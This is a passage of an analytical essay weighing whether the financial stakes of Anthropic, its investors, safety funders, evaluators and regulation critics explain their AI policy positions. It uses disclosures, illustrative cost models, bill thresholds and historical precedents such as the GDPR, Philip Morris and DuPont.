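- Nonprofits file a yearly tax return, Form 990, with their income and the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff. It often appears more than a year late, and a public charity can keep its donors' names private.
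- Some foundations publish databases of their grants, with the amount and purpose of each.
- Federal officials disclose their assets, usually in broad ranges. An official who wants to work on something that affects his own holdings needs an ethics waiver, and a published waiver normally describes what he has sold and kept.
- Researchers disclose interests at the end of their papers, if they remember and the journal asks.

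None of these documents records a motive. They narrow down what a motive could be.

### Anthropic's shares and who owns them

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its prospectus is the most detailed account of any frontier developer's finances. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). It was the largest listing on record. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion before fees, and existing shareholders received about $2 billion (Observer, *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO*, 2026).

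Those shareholders were the seven founders. Each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* put their combined fortunes at roughly $140 billion, which at the offer price means each still held about 240 million shares. A $1 change in the share price therefore changes each founder's fortune by about $240 million. Between the close of the first day ($97.17) and 25 November ($82.79), each lost around $3.5 billion on paper.

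With holdings that size, a law that raised the company's value by 1% would make each founder about $200 million richer, and one that lowered it by 1% would cost each founder as much. Critics are right that Amodei has an enormous financial interest in AI policy, but they still have to show which policies would raise the company's value.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, each would keep about $4 billion. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes the pledges as expressions of intent with no legal force, and that the founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients. In late October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledges at less than $80 billion, based on the last private share price. At the offer price, they were worth $112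 billion. Founders who mean to keep the pledge have less to gain personally, but a higher share price would still give them more money for causes they care about.

Control matters as well as ownership, because the people who decide Anthropic's policy may not be the ones who profit from it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of "financially disinterested" people who can choose a majority of the board, but the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would give the people with the most shares the final say.

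### What Anthropic earns from new models

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The company also tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes. Anthropic therefore seems to have a strong reason to oppose any slowdown.

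The 80% figure needs careful interpretation, though. Customers tend to move to the newest model when one appears, but many would presumably keep paying for the current one if nothing replaced it. Sales are at risk mainly when a competitor releases something better. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Anthropic concedes its safety measures may let less cautious competitors improve their models faster than it does. A pause by Anthropic alone would therefore be expensive, while a pause by everyone might cost it little and would let it earn money from each model for longer.

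This fits the position that thezvi found in the prospectus, that Anthropic will take in embedded evaluators on its own but won't pace its development unless the rest of the industry does too. One would expect this position from a company protecting its market share, but also from a company that thinks pausing alone would give the lead to someone less careful, and the finances can't show which explanation is right.

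An industry-wide pause could also hurt Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's flagship. If the pause didn't cover Moonshot, Anthropic's customers could soon have a cheaper model that was nearly as good. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to want any pause to cover open-weight developers, and it is fair to check whether its proposals reflect that preference.

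Anthropic's commitments to suppliers give it a financial reason not to slow down. It has promised to spend about $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, with $70.7 billion of that due within a year of 30 September. At the end of October, its sales were running at $81 billion a year. It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it isn't about to run out of money, but it ordered the computing on the assumption that sales would keep growing quickly.

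Automated research could be an even greater conflict of interest. Anthropic calls it "closing the loop", meaning that its models do the work of building better models, and in thezvi's reading the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to do this. Amodei has proposed that the government test models for this ability and block releases that fail. A strict test would threaten the core of his business plan, so here he has argued for a rule against his company's apparent interest. But a lax test that Anthropic could pass and others couldn't could benefit the company.

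In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors fill 93 pages of the filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used about 38 pages for its risks when it went public in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Someone who believes Anthropic uses alarm as advertising may see these warnings as more of it, though Mowshowitz thought the document played down the danger. Lawyers write these lists to protect the company from lawsuits, so the lists are poor evidence of what the founders believe.

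### Shareholders who compete with Anthropic or supply it

Anthropic's largest outside shareholders have mixed interests. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that Amazon owns 14.7% and Google 13.7%. At the offer price, Google's stake was worth about $147 billion. Google also rents computers to Anthropic and sells competing models. If a rule moved customers from Google to Anthropic, Google would lose some sales but recover part of the money through its shares and its cloud business.

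Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside the listing, with Nvidia and Google taking $10 billion each. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has complained about excessive alarm over AI, but Nvidia now has money in the company that critics most often accuse of spreading it. Nvidia profits when Anthropic buys or rents more chips, so it can want Anthropic to grow and also to stop talking about slowing down.

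### Foundations, fellows and nonprofit pay

The biggest funder of AI safety work has long been Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Since 2014, it has directed more than $4 billion in grants for causes including AI, malaria and farm animals. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Open Philanthropy has close links to the AI companies. When it granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed on the grant page that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who was working at OpenAI. The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky has since gone to work there. According to press reports in 2025, Moskovitz had moved his Anthropic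 shares, worth around $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle so that he wouldn't profit from them. That removes his personal gain, but a charitable fund that holds the shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

Other donors have different stakes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round and helped found the Future of Life Institute. The six-month pause that the institute called for in 2023 would have applied to a company he partly owned. The institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, whose fortune came from cryptocurrency, not from selling AI models. In 2021 he gave it tokens worth about $665 million on paper. "Billionaire-backed" is a fair description of both men's giving, but it doesn't mean they share a financial interest in AI rules.

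In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico described a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some fellows worked on AI legislation. Critics told him that this shifted Congress's attention from present dangers to remote ones, and that licensing rules might benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon answered that it didn't choose fellows for their belief in long-term risk or ask them to pursue particular policies.

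The reply addresses whether fellows are given instructions, but it doesn't fully address selection. A fellowship funded by people worried about AI will probably attract applicants who share the worry, even if nobody asks them about it. The reporting established who paid the fellows, but it didn't show that a bill changed because of them. Two months later Bordelon reported on another group of AI fellows in the Senate, who worked under a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Anyone who objects to Horizon's fellows because of who pays them should object to these too, and the companies had a more obvious stake in the bills.

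Pay is the simplest thing to check when someone says that safety advocates are in it for the money. Nonprofit tax returns can reveal surprisingly high pay. OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still purely a nonprofit, according to its tax return for that year. Today's safety nonprofits generally pay far less. Their researchers often earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a comfortable living, but they don't receive shares.

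Employees of the AI companies stand to gain mostly through their shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Anthropic has some 5,300 staff, about half of whom take part in its equity donation programme, and Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock. That is nearly $9 million per participant, counting only the stock they are giving away. Early employees must account for much of the total, so a typical recent recruit has less.

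A skilled researcher who wanted to get rich would therefore do better to join a frontier developer than a safety nonprofit. This weakens the claim that advocates exaggerate for the salary, at least for those who could get a job at a developer. The argument is weaker for a communications officer or a policy analyst, whose other options may pay no more than the nonprofit does. Comparing salaries also doesn't account for any influence or status that advocates gain.

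The stock pledges create a newer problem. Anthropic matches its employees' gifts and has put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund. Canelakes calculated that the fund, the pledges and the matches together would be worth about $136 billion at the offer price, more than thirty times everything Coefficient Giving has granted. Much of the money will probably go to causes unrelated to AI, and most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until next spring. Even so, safety groups may soon hope for grants whose size depends on Anthropic's share price. They would then benefit financially from Anthropic's success and goodwill, so one should worry that they will be too gentle with the company, although they are usually accused of being too alarmed.

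### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The best-documented case of a safety advocate with a stake in a rule is Dan Hendrycks. The political arm of his Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and he also co-founded Gray Swan, whose software tests AI models and protects them from misuse. Critics accused him of selling a solution to the problem the bill was meant to address.

Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, and the news site Pirate Wires pointed out the connection almost immediately. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its final version would have required their developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Critics alleged that Hendrycks was helping write a law that would create customers for his company.

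He gave up his shares within days. In a statement that month, he said he was divesting "to send a clear signal" and would keep advising Gray Swan without pay. He added that he had taken no equity in xAI, which he advised for a salary of one dollar, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to sell their own holdings. None of them is known to have accepted. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

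Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, and for several months it was serious. Unlike a shareholder in Anthropic, he owned part of a business that could have sold services because of one requirement in one bill. Legislators deserved to hear about that from him before they read about it in the press. He sold his stake after the criticism, so the sale can't show what he would have done if nobody had noticed.

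The case doesn't show that the shares produced his opinion. He organised a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, more than a year before Gray Swan offered anything for sale, and he kept supporting SB 1047 after he had nothing to gain from it. The likely profit was also uncertain, because the bill named no auditor and at first covered only a handful of developers, whose business Gray Swan would have had to compete for. Gray Swan's other founders didn't all have the same reason to want the law. One of them, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, two weeks before OpenAI opposed the bill.

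Hendrycks's sale is also a useful standard for everyone else. Before the final vote, he sold the stake that critics complained about, so nobody has since had to estimate how much it influenced him.

### What the accusers own

Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has investments on several sides of the argument. It has put money into Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and into many start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Strict rules on open weights would threaten those holdings. But the firm has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, two frontier developers that would benefit if regulation did create a cartel. Andreessen himself sits on the board of Meta, which has released many of its models as open weights.

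So part of the firm's portfolio would profit from the regulatory capture that Andreessen warns about. He could cite this as evidence of his sincerity, much as Amodei cites rules that burden Anthropic. But the firm probably expects light regulation to be best for its portfolio as a whole, because a venture fund makes its money by investing in companies before they become large. That gives it a financial interest in fewer rules of nearly every kind.

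David Sacks was a venture investor before he became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and he kept his position at his firm, Craft Ventures. In 2025 the White House gave him ethics waivers for both subjects, saying that he had sold or was selling much of his holdings and that the rest was too small to affect his judgement. That November The New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, directly or through funds, and judged that at least 449 had ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, said he had followed the ethics rules, and had his lawyers write to the newspaper.

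The stake may be smaller than the count suggests. Many of the 449 were software companies that advertise AI features, and a rule for frontier developers might never apply to them. The count also doesn't measure what the investments were worth. But if METR isn't independent because of its links to Anthropic's investors, as Sacks claims, then an official with hundreds of AI-related investments isn't independent either. The waivers made his work legal but left his financial interest in place.

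Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so AI rules threaten a smaller share of its income than of Anthropic's. But Meta would struggle to comply with a rule requiring it to recall or shut down a model whose weights it has published. Nvidia's most direct stake is in export controls, which determine whether it may sell its best chips in China. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter controls, and Nvidia has publicly mocked its arguments. Each company's position matches its business interests, since tighter controls would reduce Nvidia's sales and weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

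Academics can have stakes that readers never hear about. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and his colleagues compared demands for more evidence before regulating AI with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. They noted that 5 of the 17 people who wrote one paper against early regulation had AI industry ties that the paper didn't disclose. Those five may have believed what they wrote, and the other twelve signed the same text. But without the disclosure, readers took the paper for the view of people with nothing at stake. Computer science professors often found or advise companies, so it is worth looking up their outside positions before counting them as neutral, whichever side they are on.

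### Money in politics

Leading the Future is a super PAC that opposes strict state laws on AI and wants a single national standard. It began in August 2025 with support from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally, as did his wife. It said it had raised $125 million, including pledges, by the end of that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law. Meta set up its own super PACs, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

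On the other side, Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The two efforts on the opposing side together had nearly five times that much. The comparison is rough because the sums cover different periods, some of the money was promised but not yet spent, and Public First Action has other donors. As a political nonprofit, it doesn't have to name them, so the safety side's total funding is harder to count than Leading the Future's.

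Lobbying reports show a similar gap in 2024, when Meta spent about $24.4 million on lobbying the federal government, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta's figure covers all its federal lobbying, including on issues such as privacy and children's safety, so only part of it concerned AI.

These amounts are tiny compared with the revenues of the businesses that supply them. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its $40 million was about five hours of revenue. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe could easily spend that much on politics, and so could a company that wanted an advantage over its competitors. The spending does show that the donors think the rules will matter to them. The target can reveal more than the amount. When a super PAC tries to defeat the legislator who wrote a particular law, its donors evidently object to that law, whatever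 they say about regulation in general.

The table sets out the main stakes. Where it gives two directions, the party's holdings alone can't predict which rules it should favour.

| Party | Stake | Direction in which it pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and its founders | About $140 billion of founders' shares at the offer price; revenue that depends on new models; about $900 billion of spending commitments | Against pausing alone; possibly for a pause that also binds competitors and open-weight developers |
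| OpenAI's leaders | Shares in a frontier developer that hopes to list | Same as Anthropic; Brockman's donations go to opponents of strict state laws |
| Amazon and Google | Together 28.4% of Anthropic, plus cloud sales to it; Google also competes with it | For Anthropic's growth; mixed on rules that favour it over others |
| Nvidia | Chip sales; $10 billion of Anthropic stock | Against pacing and export controls |
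| Meta | Advertising business; models with published weights | Against shutdown or recall duties that reach open weights |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Start-ups and open-weight developers, but also OpenAI and xAI | Mostly against rules; part of the portfolio could gain from rules that protect large developers |
| David Sacks | Hundreds of technology investments, many with some tie to AI | Against rules that reach start-ups; little effect from rules limited to the largest developers |
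| Coefficient Giving and its main donors | Past ties to OpenAI and Anthropic; Anthropic shares in a nonprofit vehicle | For Anthropic's success; no clear direction on a particular rule |
| Safety nonprofits | Donations, influence, and possible grants from Anthropic's staff and fund | For keeping AI risk prominent; towards leniency with Anthropic |
| Evaluators | Fees or grants, and influence | For compulsory testing; towards leniency with whoever chooses them |
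| Dan Hendrycks, until July 2024 | Shares in Gray Swan | For the audit requirement in SB 1047 |
| Academics with undisclosed company ties | Shares, fees or posts at AI companies | Depends on the company; often against rules that would reach it |

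## Working out whether a rule would pay its supporters

We can't tell from shareholdings alone whether a law would raise or lower a company's value. We also have to compare what the law would cost the company with what it would cost everyone else.

### How raising rivals' costs works

In their 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs*, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman contrasted the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells below cost until its competitors go bankrupt. The predator loses money for as long as the price war lasts and may never recover it. Raising competitors' costs works faster because they have to charge more or sell less straight away. The company can then raise its own prices even if no competitor leaves the market.

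The strategy can pay even if it raises the company's own costs. For that to happen, Salop and Scheffman say, the price customers will pay for the company's current output must rise by more than the company's average cost. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost of making something and $8 to a small company's. If the market price then rises by $4, the large company makes $3 more on each sale. In one of their examples, an industry-wide wage rise in coal mining could help big mechanised companies because smaller mines used more labour per ton.

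Rules for AI can also hold up a product, so the sum needs another term:

net gain = profit from weakened competitors − cost of complying − profit lost to delay

A cost proportional to sales, such as a 1% levy, takes the same share of revenue from every company. Fixed costs hurt small companies most because they are the same whatever a company's size. Sacks based his objection to Amodei's November essay on this point. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He thought the costs would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

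### A worked example

All the numbers here are illustrative assumptions:

- A large AI company has yearly revenue of $65 billion, somewhat below Anthropic's rate this autumn. A small one has $100 million.
- A rule costs each of them $50 million a year for staff, tests and auditors.
- In one version, the rule also holds up the large company's newest model for six weeks. During that time it loses 20% of its revenue, because some customers wait and others buy elsewhere.

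The $50 million compliance cost is less than 0.1% of the large company's revenue and 50% of the small one's. The delay costs the large company $65 billion × 6/52 × 20%, or about $1.5 billion. The large company would need about 2.3% more revenue to make up for the delay, and about 2.4% more to cover the compliance cost too.

| Version of the rule | Cost to the large company | Cost to the small company | What the large company must gain to break even |
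|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance only, no exemption | 0.08% of revenue | 50% of revenue | $50 million, half the sales of one small competitor |
| Compliance only, exempt below $500 million | 0.08% | Nothing | $50 million, but the small competitor is no weaker |
| Compliance and delay, no exemption | 2.4% | At least 50% | $1.55 billion, all the sales of about 16 small competitors |

So the accusation fits a rule that requires expensive paperwork much better than one that imposes a delay. A large company can recover the cost of an audit by driving out start-ups, but it would have to drive out many of them to recover the cost of a six-week wait. It could also break even by raising its prices 2.4% without losing customers, or by taking business from another large company.

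The example is crude because it treats revenue as profit. If half of each extra dollar of sales went to computing costs, the company would need $100 million of new sales to pay for $50 million of compliance. The 20% loss is also much too high if every competitor has to wait, because customers would then have nothing better to switch to. A delay for everyone could cost the large company very little, though the company wouldn't gain much from its competitors' delay either.

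### Which companies the thresholds catch

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American bills usually combine a high threshold for computing power with a test of cost or revenue. Whether a rule applies to start-ups depends on the revenue test.

The figures for the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal draft, come from Roll Call, and those for the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic (2026) published its own thresholds in its June *Advanced AI Framework*.

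| Law or proposal | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train; also those who spent over $10 million and at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations on adapting such a model |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
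| Great American AI Act (draft) | Public safety frameworks for large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Anthropic's June framework | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that also have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
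| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Operators of systems built with more than $100 million of computing, with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from them |

Illinois's SB 315, like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, deals with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Meeting these requirements costs far less than delaying a release. If a company with only $100 million in revenue trained a frontier model, SB 53 would require it to publish a report about the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but not to write the full safety framework.

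Sacks attacked the computing threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, which was 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is low on its own. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But the June framework covers a company only if it also meets the revenue or spending test. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told reporters the draft represented the framework's proposals. If the draft kept both tests, a start-up with $50 million in sales and ordinary research spending would be exempt, and Sacks's complaint about start-ups would mostly fail.

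Anthropic has changed its position on both numbers. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point" but worried that some powerful models would not be covered. It now proposes 10²⁵. It has also raised the revenue below which it would exempt a company. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* of July 2025 exempted start-ups, and PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reported a cutoff of around $100 million. The June figure is five times that. A company trying to burden start-ups would have little reason to raise the revenue cutoff.

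Drafting problems could still hurt smaller companies. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the frontier keeps moving, so a fixed computing threshold eventually covers companies that may be unable to comply. He prefers to regulate companies instead of models. A revenue threshold, however, makes costs jump when a company crosses it. In the worked example, a business whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would owe $50 million, about 10% of its revenue.

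The spending test could also apply to a newcomer that has raised billions of dollars but has no customers yet. Such a company is a more serious competitor to Anthropic than a small start-up. Still, $50 million is at most 5% of its research spending, so compliance is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

A business that adapts someone else's large model may use very little computing power itself. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for adapted models, but Anthropic's framework refers only to developing models "requiring more than" 10²⁵ operations, so a bill would have to specify whose operations count. Most businesses that adapt models would fall below the revenue line anyway, but a bank or a retailer with an AI division might not.

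### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed a law with five parts, which Hot Air and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* both summarise:

1. Risk assessments. A company would assess each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
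3. Embedded evaluators at every frontier company.
4. A speed limit on AI that improves AI. For 60 to 90 days at first, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later frontier models, except perhaps for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. Pacing. A qualified agency would set thresholds of capability, and block models that passed them without adequate safety measures.

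Diario TI adds that the law would cover only frontier companies, and that Amodei gave no values for the thresholds in the fifth principle.

The first three are mostly fixed costs. If Anthropic's reported five-year, $1 billion contract with Accenture is any guide, evaluators could cost $200 million a year. That is 0.3% of $65 billion, but 40% of $500 million. A mid-sized developer would presumably hire a smaller team, but it would still want the law to allow that.

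The wait in the fourth principle would cost a company less than it seems to, because the company could still sell the new model while it waited. It would lose money later, when its next model arrived late. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The result depends on the forecasting model's assumptions, but if it is roughly right, the wait would not cost Anthropic much money, and it would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

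Who gains from the wait depends on how the rule defines "significantly more capable". If it means more capable than the company's own last model, every company waits equally. If it means more capable than any existing model, only the leader waits, and its competitors catch up. A law would also have to specify whether a competitor could buy the new model and use it for the research its maker had to postpone.

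The fifth principle gives Anthropic its most plausible chance of a large gain. Suppose the agency adopted safety requirements that Anthropic already met and OpenAI and Google didn't. Anthropic could keep selling its best model while they waited for approval, and could fairly easily win 2.4% more revenue from companies of that size. The same would happen if Anthropic's safety work really were better, but then it would deserve the reward. A critic should therefore look at who writes the requirements and whether a company can meet them with methods other than Anthropic's.

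An American slowdown wouldn't bind Chinese competitors such as Moonshot, but Amodei also wants export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* counts chip controls among the measures that would crush his competition. Obeying those controls would cost Anthropic almost nothing, so they are the part of his programme that would most clearly profit the company. The security argument for them has to be judged separately.

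Investors seemed to like the essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day. At that price, each founder was about $1.8 billion richer on paper. The rise doesn't show how much investors thought the law was worth, because the shares were less than two weeks old and had been swinging widely, and the essay changed the odds of a law only slightly. A better test would be how competitors' shares moved. If investors had expected the law to help Anthropic at its competitors' expense, Google's and Meta's shares should have fallen by more than the rest of the market while Anthropic's rose.

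### Gains that don't come from competitors

A rule can also benefit a company by protecting it from something worse. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a Politico report that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation now thought his improvised crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed.

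Anthropic's draft bill would have made such a suspension much harder. According to TechSpot, the government could have blocked a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control. Only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and it would have had to convince a federal judge in Washington.

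We can estimate the value of such protection with more illustrative numbers. If a three-week suspension cost the large company 20% of its revenue for that period, it would lose $750 million. If the chance of a suspension in any year were 10%, a law that removed the danger would be worth $75 million a year. That is more than the $50 million compliance cost, so the company would profit from the law even if it hurt no competitors.

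Overriding state law can pay in a similar way, because it replaces many sets of duties with one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act would restrict state laws on model development for three years. OpenAI's own plan for federal rules covered overriding state law in far more detail than thresholds, measurement or the bodies that would assess models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This imbalance is only moderate evidence of motive. A company that wanted safety rules quickly might be expected to work hardest on the parts meant to detect danger, but those parts are also the hardest to write.

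Legal immunity is another possible benefit. Under Ball's 2025 proposal, companies that opted into private certification would be protected from some lawsuits when customers misused their models. He openly described this protection as the incentive to join.

The proposals in Amodei's November essay would benefit Anthropic much less than the company's draft bill would. Anthropic had agreed to revise that bill after the backlash Stanciuc (2026) described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay's proposals would let states go further than federal law in most areas. In a passage that thezvi reproduced, Amodei also rejects any protection from liability for companies that comply.

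### Kill switches and models that nobody can recall

A kill switch looks like a clear case of raising rivals' costs, because open-weight developers can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. Ball notes that they often can't monitor use either, and can't guarantee their safeguards, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. A law that required every developer to be able to stop every copy of its models would cost Anthropic little and would in effect ban new open-weight models.

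The bills legislators have written are narrower. SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of the models and adapted versions they controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that operate a system, so the duty seems to fall on a cloud company that sells access to an open-weight model, not on a developer that only published it. The yearly updates to the Act's definitions could change that.

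Being ordered to use a shutdown switch would also cost a company much more than having one. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion would lose about $1.25 billion if it shut down completely for a week, and more if customers left for good. Only companies that can shut down their systems face that risk. Some customers might even prefer an open-weight model because no government could turn it off, in which case the law would help the competitors it supposedly harms.

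A narrow bill that leaves out smaller, downloadable models gives Anthropic little advantage, so it is poor support for the accusation. But it also doesn't protect anyone from those models, which, according to Ya Libnan, have long worried safety advocates because people can strip them of their guardrails. If Congress extended the duty to published weights, the public might be safer, though Anthropic would probably also make more money.

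### Three laws that some large companies could live with

Critics of AI regulation often say that strict rules help big companies. The effects of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, offer some evidence for this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share.

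By the end of that year, both changes had disappeared overall, though the effect lasted among advertising suppliers. People who cite the 17% seldom mention this. The law also appears to have harmed small developers. Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied apps in Google's store and found that about a third of them left because of the law and that the number of new apps fell by half.

The GDPR is an awkward precedent for accusing a rule's supporters of seeking profit, because Google and Facebook gained from it even though American technology companies had lobbied hard to weaken it. It also applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, whatever its revenue, whereas the AI bills with a $500 million revenue threshold would exempt most of the companies that struggled with the GDPR.

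Philip Morris is the best example of a market leader that asked for regulation. It sold about half of America's cigarettes when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, and it had supported such a law for years. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. They reasoned that advertising limits make it hard for other brands to win customers from the best-known one, and that new products would need the agency's permission. Several competitors sued over the marketing rules, but Philip Morris did not join them.

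Ten years later, Philip Morris still had about half the market, and total cigarette sales had fallen by roughly 30%, continuing a long decline. The law may have protected market share the company would otherwise have lost, but it evidently didn't create a monopoly. Fixed costs weren't the main issue either, since tobacco companies pay for the agency's work in proportion to their sales. Health groups supported the same bill because smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, and Philip Morris's support didn't weaken that argument.

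DuPont's case is closer to the suspicion about Amodei's fifth principle. In the 1980s DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. It resisted regulation for over a decade, then supported international limits in 1986, a year before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argued that DuPont expected to profit. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell substitutes at a much higher price.

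The hazard was still real. In their 2022 assessment, United Nations scientists expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Someone who rejected the limits in 1987 because DuPont stood to gain would have been fairly accurate about the company but wrong about the policy.

Limits on CFC production were going to raise prices and give a windfall to the companies still allowed to make the chemicals. The US Congress therefore taxed CFCs from 1990, and part of the windfall went to the Treasury. Legislators who suspect that an AI law would enrich Anthropic could do something similar, for example by charging frontier developers a share of their revenue to pay for evaluators.

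### Whether AI is especially easy to capture

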